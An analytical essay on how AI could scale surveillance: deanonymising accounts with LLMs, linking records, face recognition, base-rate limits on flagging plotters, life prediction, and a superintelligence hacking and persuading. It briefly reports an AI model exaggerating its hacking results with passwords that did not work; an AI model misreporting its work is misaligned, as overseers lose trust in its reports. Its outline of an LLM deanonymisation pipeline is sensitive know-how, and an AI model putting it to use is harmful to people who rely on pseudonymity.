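One person's speech comes to about 7 million tokens a year. If a model reread everyone's past year of speech every day, the cost would rise from $5.8 billion to more than $2 trillion. It would probably be higher still, because chips process long documents less efficiently. Epoch AI estimated that systems able to write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token requests would manage only 500 million with 128,000-token requests. Many companies give large discounts for rereading the same text, but a 90% discount would still leave a bill of over $200 billion.

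Keeping a short profile of each person would be much cheaper. Every evening, the model could read a person's 2,000-token summary along with that day's speech and write a new version. At $0.10 per million tokens for input and $0.40 for output, this would add about $3 billion a year for the whole world. Comparing profiles with one another would cost extra.

A profile keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. If the clerk in Karachi mentioned a sofa in March, and the police found rifles inside one in June, his profile would probably not include the March remark. The agency would need to keep the full transcripts so it could search them again. Storing a year of the world's speech as text would cost about $65 million a year, which is too little to justify deleting it.

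## Linking records to identify and profile people

A transcript of somebody's calls is much more useful to an agency that knows the person's name, and more useful still if the agency can link it to that person's bank records, photos and other phones. Suppose the shipping clerk in Karachi buys a second phone to talk to his cousin and registers it under a false name. The phone spends every night at the same address as his first one and every working day at the same port. Anyone who compares the two phones' location records can see that one man probably carries both, although neither set would show this alone.

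### How few details it takes

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. The United States has over 30,000 postcodes where people live, and people under 80 have about 30,000 possible birth dates. Together with sex, that makes well over a billion combinations for about 340 million people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three facts single out 87% of Americans. In the 1990s she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and used it to find the state governor's records in hospital data without names.

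Places and times can identify people in the same way. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records covering 1.5 million people and found that four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Each point gave only the hour and the area around a phone mast. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell with roughly the tenth root of the resolution. By that rule, four points from data ten times coarser would still single out about 75% of people.

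After singling out a trail, someone still has to work out whose it is, either by finding a few points with a name attached, such as a parking fine or a post from a concert, or by checking who lives where the phone is at night. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI can put names to thousands of anonymous phone trails faster than any person could. That is plausible, but they give no error rate. Brokers' trails also tend to have more gaps than a phone company's, because an app may report a location only when someone opens it.

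### Guessing traits from text

A language model can often work out facts that people never state. Someone who posts about being exhausted after Morgestraich, the 4 a.m. start of Basel's carnival, probably lives in or near Basel. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well models make such guesses from the comments of real Reddit users. The test used 520 profiles, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). People had labelled each profile with the user's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income.

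GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. With three guesses per trait, the best result was 95%. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster. The accuracy figures cover all the traits, including easy ones such as sex, which a coin toss would get right half the time. The correct answers came from people who labelled the profiles, so the study mostly measured whether a model could match a careful human reader.

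The survey argues that the risk isn't unique to language models, since they only speed up what a person could do. This is true but not very reassuring, because most people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody caring enough to spend an afternoon reading their old comments. Staab and colleagues also found that running the text through an anonymising tool first gave little protection. Such tools can delete a name but leave in other identifying clues, such as a mention of a carnival.

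### Matching accounts

Knowing that a poster is a 40-year-old nurse in Basel might narrow the search to a few hundred people. Naming the poster usually means matching the account to another one that carries a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A model reads each account's posts and lists details that could identify the author, such as jobs, cities and hobbies.
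2. The system turns each list into numbers, as in search by meaning, and finds the accounts with the closest lists.
3. A model picks the most likely match from this shortlist. In some of the tests it could also decline to pick, and a stronger model then checked its choice.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a threshold.

Precision and recall measure how well a system links records. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies. Raising the threshold for reporting a match usually improves precision and lowers recall.

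| Test | People to identify | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match one person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match one person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Name Hacker News users with an AI agent that searches the web | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
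| Name scientists from interview transcripts with a similar agent | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method found only 0.1% of people at the same precision. It was adapted from a technique for matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. That technique needs tidy data such as star ratings, whereas a language model can work from rambling comments. People are also much easier to identify when they write more. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more.

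The interviews are the most realistic case because the scientists really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted conversations with 125 of them about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. They had no answer key, so they checked its matches by hand, and judged nine to be right and two wrong. An earlier study by Li, the nearest thing to a replication, had named six of 24 scientists from the same transcripts, a similar success rate.

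The Hacker News results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers knew the right answers because these users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the users weren't trying to stay anonymous. A model removed the names and links before the test, but people who don't mind being found probably also reveal more in their posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for this reason. They argue that precision should carry over to other people, since there is no reason to expect a cautious system to guess wrongly more often about them.

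I'd doubt that for anyone who has no account to find, because any match for such a person is wrong.

Every LinkedIn user in the main test had a match. The researchers separately examined what happens when some people don't, using 5,000 extra Reddit users without a match. They estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system could identify 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

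A sample of 5,000 is too small to support that estimate. At those odds, 10 million people would include 1,000 with a match, and the system would correctly identify 90 of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only about ten false matches, or one per million people. But a system that makes no false matches in a sample of 5,000 could still have a true rate of one in 5,000, which would produce about 2,000 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones.

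Careful anonymisation may still work. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people from anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia text. Lermen and colleagues didn't release their code or data, to avoid helping stalkers, which was reasonable but makes their results harder to check.

### Comparing a billion records

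An agency might want to link far more than 89,000 accounts. Comparing every pair of n records takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A thousand records make about 500,000 pairs, and a billion make 5 × 10^17. Having a model read 1,000 tokens for each pair in the billion records would cost $50 trillion at $0.10 per million tokens.

Comparing lists of numbers takes far less computation than having a model read the records. If each list held 1,000 numbers, comparing all the pairs would take about 10^21 operations, which a thousand modern AI chips could in theory finish in under 20 minutes. The number of pairs is therefore mainly a problem when the model has to read them. If it read only the 100 closest candidates for each record, it would have 100 billion pairs to judge, at a cost of about $10 million.

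An index reduces the work further by letting the system skip most comparisons. For example, an agency could sort a billion records into a million groups of 1,000 and compare records only within each group, which would leave a millionth of the pairs. But the system will miss matches between records in different groups. If the groups depend on year of birth and a clerk typed 1978 instead of 1987, the system will never compare that record with the right one. Shortlists can also leave out the right match. In the test that split Reddit comments by date, the right account was among the 15 closest for only about 80% of people, so the model could not find the other 20%.

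Larger databases also contain more people who resemble each other. On the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, although 100 million is over a thousand times the size of the largest pool they tested.

### Faces

Face recognition software also turns each image into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID at about one in a million. That is fine for a phone, but a search of 12 million faces with the same error rate would return about 12 strangers:

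expected false matches = people in the database × chance of a false match per comparison

The software would need a false-match rate of about one in 12 billion to return a stranger in only one search in 1,000. This assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because relatives look alike.

The best facial recognition software is very accurate in the main public tests, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. In February 2023 the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In July 2024 ID Tech Wire reported that another developer, Innovatrics, missed 0.11% of people at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 searches. In a press release that doesn't give the underlying error rates, IDEMIA Public Security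 (2026) says it came first in the latest 12-million test and cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since 2025.

Face recognition results depend heavily on the photo. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, says that a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the photo is recent, unaltered and reasonably clear. Security camera images are often not clear enough. Grother shows that a face only 32 pixels wide can get a high similarity score against a stranger's, so a blurry image can produce a false match as well as a missed one. An old photo can also cause a miss. Clearview AI's 2024 software missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose photo in the database was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers.

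False match rates also differ widely between groups of people. At a setting meant to give one false alarm in 500 searches, one program in Grother's talk returned the wrong person in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. An agency that tested this program mainly on European men would badly underestimate how many innocent women it would flag in Seoul.

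Police often use a different setting, in which the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, even if their match scores are low. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent, and an officer has to reject every one. This human review is a weak safeguard because people are poor at comparing photos of strangers, a task at which Grother says software is far better. He cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches.

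### Photos without faces

A photo can also reveal where it was taken, through road markings, plants or the shape of power poles. In 2023 Stanford researchers built PIGEON, a program that placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location and beat a top player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr. In April 2025 users of OpenAI's o3 found that a general-purpose model could often work out where their holiday photos were taken. A guess within 25 kilometres usually identifies only a city or district, but combined with the photo's date it gives a rough place and time. A person who posts one dated photo a week soon provides more than four such points.

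### Errors that spread

Linking software has to treat each device or account as belonging to one person, which is often wrong. A family tablet may combine a child's games with a grandmother's searches about her heart medication. American phone companies recycle tens of millions of numbers a year, so a new customer can inherit a stranger's history. Data from brokers may also be years old or based on guesswork.

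In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that MaxMind, a company that sells the locations of internet addresses, had assigned more than 600 million addresses to a default point near the middle of the United States because it couldn't place them more precisely. The point was on a farm in Kansas, and for years police and angry strangers turned up there looking for thieves and missing people.

Errors accumulate as a profile grows. If each link is right 95% of the time, a chain of five links is entirely right only 77% of the time. A wrong link can also cause others. Suppose a system wrongly assigns the clerk's second phone to his neighbour. The neighbour's profile now includes a cousin who deals in arms, so the system is more likely to link the neighbour to other smugglers and to count each new link as further evidence against him.

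Language models could make this worse by recording guesses as facts. If one model infers from a remark about carnival that a woman lives in Basel and adds only "lives in Basel" to her profile, the next model to read it will have no record of where the claim came from. An agency could store the source and confidence of every link, so that staff could undo a mistake and everything that followed from it. Storage is cheap enough for that, but people rarely get to see their own profiles, so many mistakes would go unnoticed.

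### What a small group can buy

| Ability | What it used to take | What a small group can get now |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a pseudonymous account | Hours of a skilled investigator's time | An AI agent, at $1 to $4 per account |
| Guessing someone's age, job or home town from their posts | A person to read the posts | A language model, at about a hundredth of the cost |
| Naming a stranger from a photo | A police or passport database | A public face-search site, if the stranger's face is online |
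| Tracing a phone's past movements | A phone company's records | Brokers' data, if a broker will sell it and the phone's apps share it |
| Joining call, bank, tax and border records | A government's legal powers | Nothing comparable, short of hacking or bribery |

The top row shows the biggest change. Unmasking 1,000 anonymous critics would cost a company $1,000 to $4,000 with an AI agent, compared with $150,000 for human investigators spending three hours per critic at $50 an hour. Some of the names would be wrong, but a company that only wanted to frighten its critics might not care.

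AI companies could try to stop this, and some of the agent's failures to name scientists may have been refusals. But each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, and Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting it. Websites can make it harder by limiting how much anyone can download, but this doesn't affect copies people have already made.

Agencies still have a large advantage because their identity records are much more complete. A small group has to match an anonymous account against LinkedIn and the public web, where many people don't appear. A government has passport, driving licence and tax records that cover almost everyone, so it mostly avoids the false matches that occur when the right person is missing. The ACLU and CDT report that ICE has already used utility records, driving licences and number plates to profile millions of US residents. A small group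 could probably identify a talkative programmer on Hacker News about as well as an agency could, but it would have little hope of finding a clerk in Karachi who posts nothing and keeps a second phone.

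## Detecting rare threats and predicting behaviour

An agency with a profile of everyone could ask a model which people are planning an attack. Because almost no one is, even a very accurate test applied to the whole population would flag far more innocent people than plotters.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory, shows how it affects the share of flags that are right:

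share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of plotters that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent people that it wrongly flags. Suppose 3,300 people in a country of 330 million are plotting attacks, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would give these results:

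- 3,300 × 99% = 3,267 plotters flagged
- 329,996,700 × 0.1% = about 330,000 innocent people flagged
- 3,267 ÷ 333,267 = about 1% of flags are right

The test gives the right answer for 99.9% of the population, but it is wrong about 99% of the people it flags.

For half the flags to be right, the test could flag only 3,267 innocent people, the same as the number of plotters it flags. In a population of 330 million, that is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the earlier rate. This is also the base rate, and the two must be about equal whenever the target is rare and the test catches nearly every case. If there were only 330 plotters, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in a million.

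Catching more plotters would barely improve the list. A test that caught all of them would add 33 people and leave the 330,000 false alarms. A stricter test that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce a far more usable list, with a third of its flags right, even if it missed half the plotters, or 1,650 people.

The NSA faced this problem in Pakistan. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about SKYNET, an NSA program that scored about 55 million mobile phones on how closely their movements and calls resembled those of known al-Qaeda couriers. At a setting that missed half the known couriers, one version had a false-alarm rate of 0.18%, which would be about 99,000 of the 55 million phones. Another version reduced the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama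 bin Laden.

Even if only 1% of the people on a list are plotters, that proportion is still a thousand times higher than in the general population. The list's usefulness depends on what the agency can do with 333,000 names.

### Checking the flags

AI could also investigate each flag. If a model can do a day of an analyst's work for $18, as estimated earlier, checking everyone on the list would cost about $6 million. Forecasting firms already sell something similar. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one firm's system reading 16 websites within two minutes of receiving a question. A forecaster who works with another firm writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

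If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 3,234 plotters and only about 330 innocent people, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But if a fifth of the innocent people on the list resembled plotters and the second check flagged them again, about 66,000 of them would remain, and fewer than 5% of the flags would be right.

A Dutch contest suggests how much different models' errors can overlap. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which people would have a child within three years. In one part of the contest, teams used government records and tested their models on about a million people. The best model wrongly predicted a child for 9% of those who didn't have one. If the top five models had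 each made this mistake independently at that rate, all five would have been wrong about roughly five of these people. Instead, they were all wrong about the same 9,724. Combining the models didn't improve the predictions.

The models shared these errors because they used mostly the same evidence. Some people probably looked likely on paper to have a child but didn't. In the same way, analysing Zaidan's phone records a second time would have flagged him again, because a journalist who interviews militants travels like a courier. His published interviews would have explained the travel, but they weren't in the phone data.

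So a second check needs new evidence. If the shipping clerk's "sofa" really was a sofa, a receipt from a furniture shop would clear him, and an AI investigator with access to the shop's records might find it in seconds. But when an angry man writes that he would like to blow up his office, there is no such record to show that he didn't mean it. AI investigation should therefore work well for correcting false alarms caused by misheard words and wrongly linked phones, but much less well for clearing people who sound dangerous and aren't.

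### Predictions that nobody can confirm

An agency also has trouble measuring how accurate its model is. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never attacks, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the attack. If it doesn't flag someone who later attacks, that person may have given no sign beforehand. Police make accuracy even harder to measure when they act on a prediction, because questioning someone may lead him to drop a plan he would otherwise have carried out.

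False alarms are easier to measure than misses because nearly everyone is innocent. If an agency tested 300,000 random people and flagged nobody, it could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000. To measure misses, it would need many known plotters, and there are few. Most of those it knows about were caught, and they may have been more careless than the rest.

This objection is weaker when the model's claim is about the present, because an agency can sometimes check it. Customs officers can open a container and see whether it holds rifles, and investigators can check some claims about existing plots. They mostly can't check predictions about who will become violent in five years.

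### The record of bulk phone records

The best public evidence on whether collecting everybody's data helps to catch terrorists comes from two 2014 reports by the US government's privacy watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board had access to classified material for both.

The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and kept them for five years. Analysts started with a number they linked to terrorism and looked up whom it had called, then whom those people had called. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. It also found, as FreeGovInfo notes, no instance in which the programme directly contributed to discovering a previously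 unknown plot.

The Board split three to two over the report, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Rachel Brand, one of the dissenters, argued that a preventive programme shouldn't have to prove itself by having already stopped an attack. This is a fair point about rare events, since a smoke alarm is worth having even if there hasn't been a fire. But the programme had achieved very little in years of operation, and the majority thought the government could get the records it needed through specific requests. Congress ended the programme with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, as the Board had recommended.

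The other report was much more favourable. The Board found that Section 702, which targets particular foreigners, had made a "substantial contribution" to fighting terrorism. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the Board had reviewed about 20 cases in which Section 702 data supported an existing investigation. In about 30 more, the data first led investigators to unknown terrorists or plots. SecurityWeek quotes the Board's rough count of "well over 100 arrests". About 15 of the cases had a connection to the United States, and about 40 involved operatives and plots abroad.

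Section 702 may have been more useful than the bulk phone programme partly because it collected what people said, while the phone programme collected only metadata. Bulk collection that includes content may be more useful than bulk metadata, as GCHQ's heavy reliance on bulk interception suggests. Neither American programme tried to score a whole population for dangerousness, so their records don't directly test whether that would work. In both, analysts normally began with somebody they already had a reason to suspect, which greatly raises the base rate. If one in ten of the people under investigation is a plotter, the original test would be right about 99% of the people it flags.

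### Predicting ordinary lives

Terrorists are too rare and too secretive for a good public test of prediction, but researchers have tested how well models predict ordinary lives. The best-known test is the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams received survey data on American children from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes included school grades and, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes, whether the household had suffered material hardship.

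The results were poor. R², a common measure of predictive accuracy, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses the average for everybody. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best R² for grades was 0.19, even though the teams had 12,942 facts about each child's life. The typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average.

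*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the six outcomes had been an unlucky choice by using the same survey to predict 484, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were fairly predictable, including household income (R² of 0.53) and the child's height (0.62), but the child's sex and height at age nine alone predicted height almost as well as the best model.

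Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A survey taken when he was nine could not have recorded these later events.

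These studies probably understate what an intelligence agency could do. They predicted outcomes six years ahead from surveys of a few thousand families, and Cantrell and colleagues used mostly older methods. An agency could update its predictions every day and, with access to Charles's computer, would have known about the video games before his mother did.

But more data doesn't always help. In the Dutch contest, the government records covered about six million people, while the survey had fewer than 1,400 with known outcomes. Models using the survey did at least as well, even after adjustments for the different share of people having children in each dataset. A simple model based on whether people said they intended to have a child beat most of the survey models that the teams submitted. Sivak and colleagues also found that training the records-based model on more than about 100,000 people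 brought little further improvement, and that a language model did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees.

This is worrying for privacy, because people who don't fill in surveys still tell their friends what they intend to do. An agency that could read their messages might learn what tax and housing records don't show. Reading messages is less helpful against plotters, who have good reason to keep their intentions out of them.

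*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attempt to predict individual choices, a language model called Chiron trained on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted their other answers and choices with a mean accuracy of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. Its estimates of personality and mood correlated only modestly with people's own reports (0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

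Chiron did better with groups. When it simulated experiments it hadn't trained on, it got the direction of the effect right 90.5% of the time, as one would expect, since individual quirks tend to cancel out in an average. A government could use such a model to guess how a city would react to a tax without being able to predict which residents would riot.

### AI forecasters

AI has improved much faster at forecasting public events. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

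Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute had acknowledged this, and said that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment supplies human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is sound. It has mattered less since September, when an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against people forecasting the same events at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. AI forecasters are clearly now in the same class as very good human ones, though one tournament doesn't prove that they are better.

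Governments are interested in AI forecasting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says Mantic, a forecasting firm, has worked for the British government. An agency could ask such a system whether a ceasefire will hold or a minister will resign, and get an answer in minutes instead of waiting weeks for a panel of experts.

A system this good at predicting elections might still be unable to pick out terrorists. Public events get plenty of news coverage, and forecasters find out within months whether they were right. Many of these events also have a reasonable chance of happening, whereas a randomly chosen person in the earlier example has a 0.001% chance of being a plotter. A forecaster who gave everyone a 0.1% chance would look sensible but would overestimate the number of plotters a hundredfold. An excellent forecaster would give nearly everyone a tiny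 probability and might give a man with several suspicious contacts 2%. That estimate would help analysts decide whose file to read next, but it wouldn't justify arresting him.

Agencies also want to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether arresting the clerk would stop the shipment or just warn his cousin. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November post on Alexander's blog, says that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on these questions.

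### What better reasoning could fix

Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from failing to find the pattern in the data, and a better model can reduce it. Irreducible error arises when people who look identical in the data turn out differently, and even a perfect reasoner could not avoid it. It is irreducible only for a given set of data and a given question. Adding a new source of data, or predicting next week instead of the next six years, can shrink it.

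| Cause of the error | Example | Could better reasoning fix it? | Could more data fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a pattern | It doesn't realise that "sofa" is a code word | Yes | Often |
| The data lacks an important fact | Tax records don't show that a couple want a baby | Only if other records hint at it | Yes |
| Something happens after the prediction | Charles starts working in the basement | No, beyond estimating how likely it is | Only once it starts to happen |
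| Chance | A couple try for a baby and don't conceive in time | No | No |

Chance is usually hard to measure, but Sivak and colleagues could estimate some of it for births. They simulated the randomness in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and worked out the best score any model could get given people's age, relationship status and intentions. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The highest possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births result from failed contraception. The best actual scores were 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with government records.

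So the scores were well below the ceiling, but it isn't clear how much a cleverer model could have raised them. Very different methods got similar scores, which suggests that missing data was a bigger problem than poor reasoning. The simulation also left out other kinds of chance, such as a couple splitting up after one of them meets someone at work.

Better reasoning can still provide earlier warnings. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If better AI gave an agency a similar improvement, the agency might spot an attack months ahead instead of weeks, but it couldn't spot one that nobody had started to think about.

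### Why repression needs less accuracy

Dissent is far more common than terrorism. Suppose that 10% of the 330 million people oppose their ruler, and that he has a much worse test than the one in the first example. It catches 70% of his opponents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- 33 million × 70% = 23.1 million opponents flagged
- 297 million × 5% = 14.9 million other people flagged
- 23.1 ÷ 38 = about 61% of flags are right

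With the same test, a counter-terrorism agency looking for 3,300 plotters would flag about 7,000 innocent people for every plotter.

The ruler also doesn't need to catch everyone. A counter-terrorism agency that misses one plotter in a hundred may face a massacre, but a ruler who catches only 70% of his critics can still intimidate the rest.

He may also care less about mistakes. To somebody deciding whether to punish the people on a list, it makes sense to do so if the chance that a flag is right is higher than

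h ÷ (h + m)

where h is how bad they think it is to harm an innocent person, and m is how bad they think it is to miss a guilty one. If they consider the two equally bad, the flag must have at least a 50% chance of being right. A ruler who thinks that missing an opponent is 200 times worse needs only 0.5%, so he would act even on a list that was 1% right. Democratic governments use low thresholds too, but normally for milder steps such as an extra search at an airport. The police in Xinjiang seem to have accepted very weak evidence for investigating people, given that their app treated avoiding the front door as suspicious.

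False alarms can still harm a ruler, however. People obey partly because they expect obedience to keep them safe. In the example, an opponent has a 70% chance of ending up on the list and a loyal citizen has a 5% chance, so staying loyal is still much safer. If the test were little better than chance, loyalty would offer little protection, and the ruler might create new enemies faster than he found old ones. People who know that a machine is reading their messages will also hide their opinions, which makes the test less accurate.

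Repression often doesn't require prediction, because the government already knows whom it dislikes. The base-rate problem doesn't arise when it starts with a list of names, such as political donors. Just Security notes that the FBI searched databases containing Section 702 material for people arrested at protests and ran checks on political donors. The court that oversees the programme called the bureau's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". Using the programme to suppress dissent would break the law, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but it wouldn't be technically difficult.

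Finding the organisers of an underground movement is harder, because there may be only a few thousand of them and they have good reason to hide. But unlike a lone attacker, an organiser has to contact other people. A ruler can also arrest all fifty people in a group chat without knowing which of them is in charge.

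## What a superintelligence connected to global data streams could do

Better reasoning might let a ruler work out which of fifty people in a group chat is in charge. The order of the replies and the wording of the instructions contain clues, and a system that reasoned better than any human analyst could probably use them. But if the real leader isn't in the chat and only talks to the others in a kitchen with no phones, the data may contain no clues to who the leader is.

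In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could probably break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of everyone's electronic communications. Axios reports that he expects something like this within a year or two, though he adds that continued progress "is not certain". The Decoder notes that critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of stoking fears to limit competition, and that it has a $200 million Pentagon contract. Despite these interests, his claims are worth checking stage by stage.

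### Breaking in

A superintelligence would get data either through connections its owner set up or by breaking into other people's computers. AI can already do some hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude models against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions in each attack. It also exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

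In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before, and the institute estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is better evidence of the risk to poorly defended companies than to well-guarded intelligence agencies.

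A smarter system should find more software flaws, because finding them mostly requires understanding code. Defenders can use the same system to find the flaws first, and Amodei accepts that attack and defence may be fairly balanced in computing. But he worries, in a footnote, that if one country has the most powerful AI in the world, other countries may be unable to defend themselves with weaker ones. His claim about "any computer system" therefore depends on a large lead over other countries' AI as well as on intelligence.

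Such a lead might not last. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI as Normal Technology* that adversaries, especially governments, can match the leading AI within months. But a few months might be enough, since an intruder who gets into a phone company may still have access six months later.

Some computers aren't connected to any network, but that doesn't fully protect them. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is thought to have reached them on a USB stick that somebody carried in. A superintelligence would need similar help, and Amodei points out that AI systems can manipulate or pay people to do things in the physical world.

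A government that owned the system could skip most of this at home, because it could order its own phone companies to connect it.

### Collecting, reading and linking

Greater intelligence improves collection less than any other part of surveillance. A street without a camera produces no video, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. A superintelligence could make better choices about what to store. It could also try to use existing devices as microphones, as spyware already does with individual phones. Amodei suggests that it could cover in-person conversations "if recording devices can be built or commandeered". Whether it could secretly record through billions of phones is conjecture, because constant recording drains batteries and creates traffic that security researchers look for.

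A superintelligence should read much better than today's models, which are weaker in languages with little text online, such as the Balochi that the clerk in Karachi speaks with his cousin. A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words, while large language models train on trillions, so a better learner could probably learn Balochi from the material that exists. A superintelligence should also invent fewer things, and notice more often that a "sofa" is out of place on a list of machine parts.

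The best public system for linking people's accounts across sites found 45% of LinkedIn users' accounts on a technology forum at 99% precision. A smarter system could find some of the rest by combining weaker clues, such as a shared spelling mistake and a similar daily routine, but it would still struggle with people who post very little.

Better reasoning would also find patterns that current prediction models miss, but it couldn't remove errors caused by missing facts or by events after the prediction. Amodei thinks a powerful AI might list everyone who disagrees with the government, even if the disagreement "isn't explicit in anything they say or do". It could infer some hidden opinions from friendships and reading habits, but it would have to guess when a person's behaviour gives no hint of their views. A ruler who cares little about mistakes might use the list anyway.

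### Persuading people

Agencies rely on police, border officers and soldiers to act on what they learn. An AI has no such forces of its own, though they may obey its owner. Software can influence people directly by talking to them, and there is now good evidence about how well this works.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

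The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
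| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
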